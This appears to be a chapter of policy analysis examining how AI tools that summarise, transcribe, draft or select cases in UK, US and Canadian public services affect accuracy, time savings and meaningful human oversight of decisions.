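The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. In October 2026 it published a transparency record for a tool that summarises the evidence in referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. One model searches the documents, another captions images and a third writes the summary, with a citation for each point. The software attaches the summary when a caseworker first opens the file. About 16 caseworkers use it for roughly 1,200 referrals a month.

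The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and then on about 140 real cases. Illingworth notes that the DBS has published no accuracy figure.

Caseworkers must review the source material and make every decision themselves. In its guidance, the DBS tells them to consider at this stage whether there is evidence of "relevant conduct" or of a risk of harm, and whether the person has worked, or might work, in a regulated role. Page 31 of Karl's file is directly relevant to the first question.

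Automated checks test whether the text follows from the passages the search retrieved but, as Illingworth points out, not whether those were the right passages, so a summary that misses a page can pass. Such mistakes are also harder to correct afterwards. Someone the DBS intends to bar receives the evidence and has eight weeks to respond, but someone whose case a caseworker wrongly closes has no reason to complain.

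The DBS lists over-reliance as a risk and proposes to address it with training, guidance, mandatory review of the sources, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth dismisses these as telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little unfair to the quality checks, since a reviewer who read Karl's whole file without the summary could find page 31, though one who started from the same summary might miss it. In Douglas County, by contrast, teams saw the score only after reaching a first decision.

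### Transcription in social work

In social work, software often shapes the case record before any file exists to check it against. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that dozens of English local authorities are piloting tools that record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template.

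The main independent research with social workers comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, the institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities during 2025. They also found that 85 authorities were using such tools. The charity CARE (2026) reports that the errors the researchers heard about included "gibberish" in people's records and false warnings of suicidal thoughts.

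A social worker who was present can catch an invented remark about suicide if she reads the draft while she still remembers the conversation, but a colleague who takes over the case a year later cannot. Social workers accepted full responsibility for the output but, according to a passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, they differed widely in how reliable they thought the tools were and what they understood by a "human in the loop". The interviews are good evidence that serious errors reach official records, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

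These records may also reach a judge. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reports a warning that the tools were affecting the integrity of written documents and posed "significant risks" for family justice.

Social workers' own notes have gaps too. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four South Korean social workers an AI scribe for two weeks of home visits to older people. The social workers said it showed them information they had missed during the interviews. A fair test would therefore compare the tool's errors with those in social workers' own notes. Four people's impressions over two weeks cannot establish which has more errors.

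### Asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is more detailed than the other agencies' claims. One tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office tested it in two decision-making units during two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty officials received summaries in the first period and 45 in the second, and each time 15 others worked without them. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. A second tool searches official information about applicants' countries, and officials must then open the full document.

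Before officials saw any interview summaries, technical specialists read them all and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed this check. Without it, officials would have had to find the faults themselves, which would have been slow because the designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple.

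Only 26 officials answered the survey the Home Office used. Of these, 42 per cent thought the summary contained the right amount of information, and 23 per cent, about six people, were not fully confident in it.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar share passed in both groups. It concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. But it does not report the sample size or pass rates, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the check could have missed. None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but such assurances are weak evidence. The call screener in Allegheny said the same about risk scores, then changed a recommendation after seeing one.

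According to the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, the Home Office fully introduced the summaries in April 2026. It does not tell applicants about the summaries or let them make corrections, although applicants are the most likely to notice that something important is missing. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold further information about its evaluation of the pilots.

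### Drafted rulings in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency has gone further, with a tool that recommends how to decide appeals over unemployment benefit. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), after a referee holds a hearing by video, the tool bases its recommendation on a comparison of the transcript with state and federal law and relevant cases. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the system, built on Google's models, retrieves material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. The referee must verify the findings and the law, and sign the ruling.

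This arrangement has two advantages over the summaries. The referee has heard the witnesses before seeing the draft. The draft also recommends a result, so the agency can count how often referees reject that recommendation.

The contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and did not gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said that staff had fixed both problems. At 90 per cent accuracy, ten of every 100 drafts would be wrong, and a referee who caught eight of them would still issue two wrong rulings. The agency could tell whether that was an improvement only if it knew how many rulings its referees got wrong without the tool.

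Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, reported that the tool had cut the time to a decision by up to 75 per cent and "significantly improved" consistency, but did not give the number of cases or the method. The Nevada Independent reported in March 2026 that low accuracy had delayed the tool, which was still some weeks from use. If so, the faster benefit payments described in the entry cannot have come from using the tool on live appeals. A later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent says the agency has since introduced it.

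### What a model could find in Canadian casenotes

For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was supervising some families for too long. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers wanted to know whether software could use caseworkers' notes to track progress towards these goals.

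They first compared the plans with the notes using a program that groups passages by theme. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model they could run locally to protect the data, to identify the notes relevant to a family's goals, and checked its output against notes they had labelled by hand. Finally, they used the model to identify which themes appeared in the notes.

The tools could flag progress or a departure from the plan, but they missed developments that took social work judgement to recognise, which were the ones practitioners wanted help with. In a hypothetical case, a model can find the note that a father attended every session of an anger course, but a social worker may attach more weight to a remark that the children fall silent when he comes in.

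The study tested models on records and did not observe caseworkers using the models. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may recognise more. But even a better model could not recover reasoning that nobody wrote down, and the Norwegian fieldwork found that caseworkers often left their reasoning out of the file.

### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

Adult social workers at Swindon, an English council, piloted an AI tool. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) credits the tool with a 63 per cent reduction in administrative time. The table compares this claim with the others.

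| Tool | Reported saving | Basis of the figure | Missing from the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum interview summaries | 23 minutes a case (32%) | Officials' own logs | Specialists' time checking summaries |
| Asylum policy search | 37 minutes a case | Officials' own logs | Cost of full deployment |
| Swindon assessments | 3.5 hours each | Council pilot, announced by government | Number of assessments, errors |
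| Nevada appeals | Draft in 5 minutes, then 10 to 30 minutes of review | Agency's statements | Results from live appeals |

A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, implies that officials took about 72 minutes to review an asylum transcript without a summary and 49 with one. Officials saved this time on reviewing transcripts, although the Home Office maintains that the summary replaces no stage of the work. They may have read faster because they knew what to look for, or they may have skipped pages, which is how Karl's caseworker missed the medicine, but the pilot's results don't show which. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to check each summary, the Home Office saved no time overall.

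With an AI transcription tool, the time Swindon's social workers spent writing up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half, and their conversation with the person who needed care fell from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. Ministers presented the tool as a way to give people more of a social worker's time, but one of the three and a half hours saved came from the conversation. Social workers may have finished sooner because they no longer paused to type, but they may also have heard less. Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, warns that saving time does not necessarily benefit the public.

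Nevada's figures add up to between 15 and 35 minutes to draft and review a ruling with the tool, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. The simplest appeals would therefore take longer, and complicated ones much less time. But complicated appeals also need the most checking, and half an hour may not be enough to compare a long hearing with the draft and verify the law.

Drafting tools are more likely than summaries to save officials time. A referee who has heard the evidence and made her decision can use a drafting tool to type less without skipping any evidence. An official who reads both a summary and the complete file has more to read, so the summary saves time only if it lets her read the file faster or read less of it.

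### Choosing whose benefit claim to review

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that recommends which Universal Credit claims to review for errors, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. The DWP says that staff will make all decisions. Critics are concerned about bias, transparency and the stress of a review.

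Staff who review a claim can decide that it is correct, but this does not change who was selected for review. Suppose that single people and couples make the same number of claims and the same number of mistakes. A model selects claims from 400 single people and 200 couples, and reviewers who never err find that 10 per cent of the selected claims in each group are wrong. They correct 40 claims from single people and 20 from couples, while 360 single people and 180 couples go through a review even though their claims were correct. Anyone who counted only the errors found would conclude that single people make twice as many mistakes as couples. A department can avoid this false conclusion by also reviewing a random sample of claims.

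An earlier DWP model, which flags risky requests for advance payments, gives some reason for concern. Counsel's *Good decision making* reports that the department's own analyses found differences by age, reported illness, nationality and whether claimants had a partner, both in who was referred by the model and in what happened to them afterwards. The direct saving was modest. In a letter to MPs, the DWP put it at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review, or at most about £700 a request. However, the department credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud.

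In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the test, because a review of accuracy is not a fraud investigation, but a claimant who has to produce documents may not notice the difference. The department has committed to saving a gross £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, partly by extending these reviews. Australia's experience is a reason to watch how such a target affects what reviewers accept as proof.

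### Do the tests of human involvement fit?

Meaningful human involvement requires authority, information and time, and Karl's caseworker had all three. She could have sent the case on, she had the whole file, and the DBS's figures imply about 75 referrals a month for each caseworker, or roughly two hours per referral. But nothing indicated that she should look at page 31. Tests of whether an official can depart from a result were written for scores, and they work reasonably well for Nevada's referees but poorly for summaries.

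The SCHUFA judgment, which treats a score as a decision if others draw strongly on it, is difficult to apply to summaries for another reason. Officials draw strongly on any summary they trust, but a court would first have to decide whether summarising an interview counts as assessing the person or predicting something about them. The Dutch authority's draft fits summaries better because it covers the order in which information appears. An office could meet that part of the draft by having caseworkers note the main facts from the documents before they open the summary.

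Older duties of fairness may matter more. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the Home Office for inadequate safeguards against inaccurate information entering decisions, and for not properly assessing how the tools affect the quality of those decisions. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the opinion concludes that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. The opinion is a legal argument published by a campaign group and does not bind the Home Office. A minister answered, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. This addresses the charge that a machine decides claims, but not the complaint that applicants cannot correct what officials read about them.

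A Universal Credit reviewer may be meaningfully involved in deciding whether a claim is correct, while the model largely determines which claimants are reviewed. To challenge the selection, a claimant would first have to show that it was itself a decision with a significant effect.

### What a transparency register can show

British central government departments must publish records of many of the algorithmic tools they use. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which bodies and tools the requirement covers and how to protect sensitive information. The register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, includes a mortgage calculator and tools that search probation logs or suggest wording for inspection reports on children's homes.

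The records show what a tool does and at what scale. According to the record for DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, claimants send around 2 million messages a month, the tool flags those that may be urgent, and staff decide what to do next. But this is the procedure the department intends, not necessarily what staff do. Pennsylvania's judges also had a procedure for consulting a risk instrument, but most of those interviewed never looked at it.

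The register is also incomplete. The Open Rights Group reported in June 2026 that neither asylum tool appeared in it. According to an ICO decision, the DWP refused in February 2025 to release a list of the AI tools it planned to register, because it intended to publish the information later. People affected may therefore not know what to look for. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

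The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced a plan to assess whether existing records achieve their original purpose. The DBS record partly achieved its purpose, because it described the automated checks well enough for an outsider to work out that they would not catch a missing page. To find out how often pages go missing, the DBS would need to have someone read a sample of closed referral files in full, without the summaries, and publish the result.
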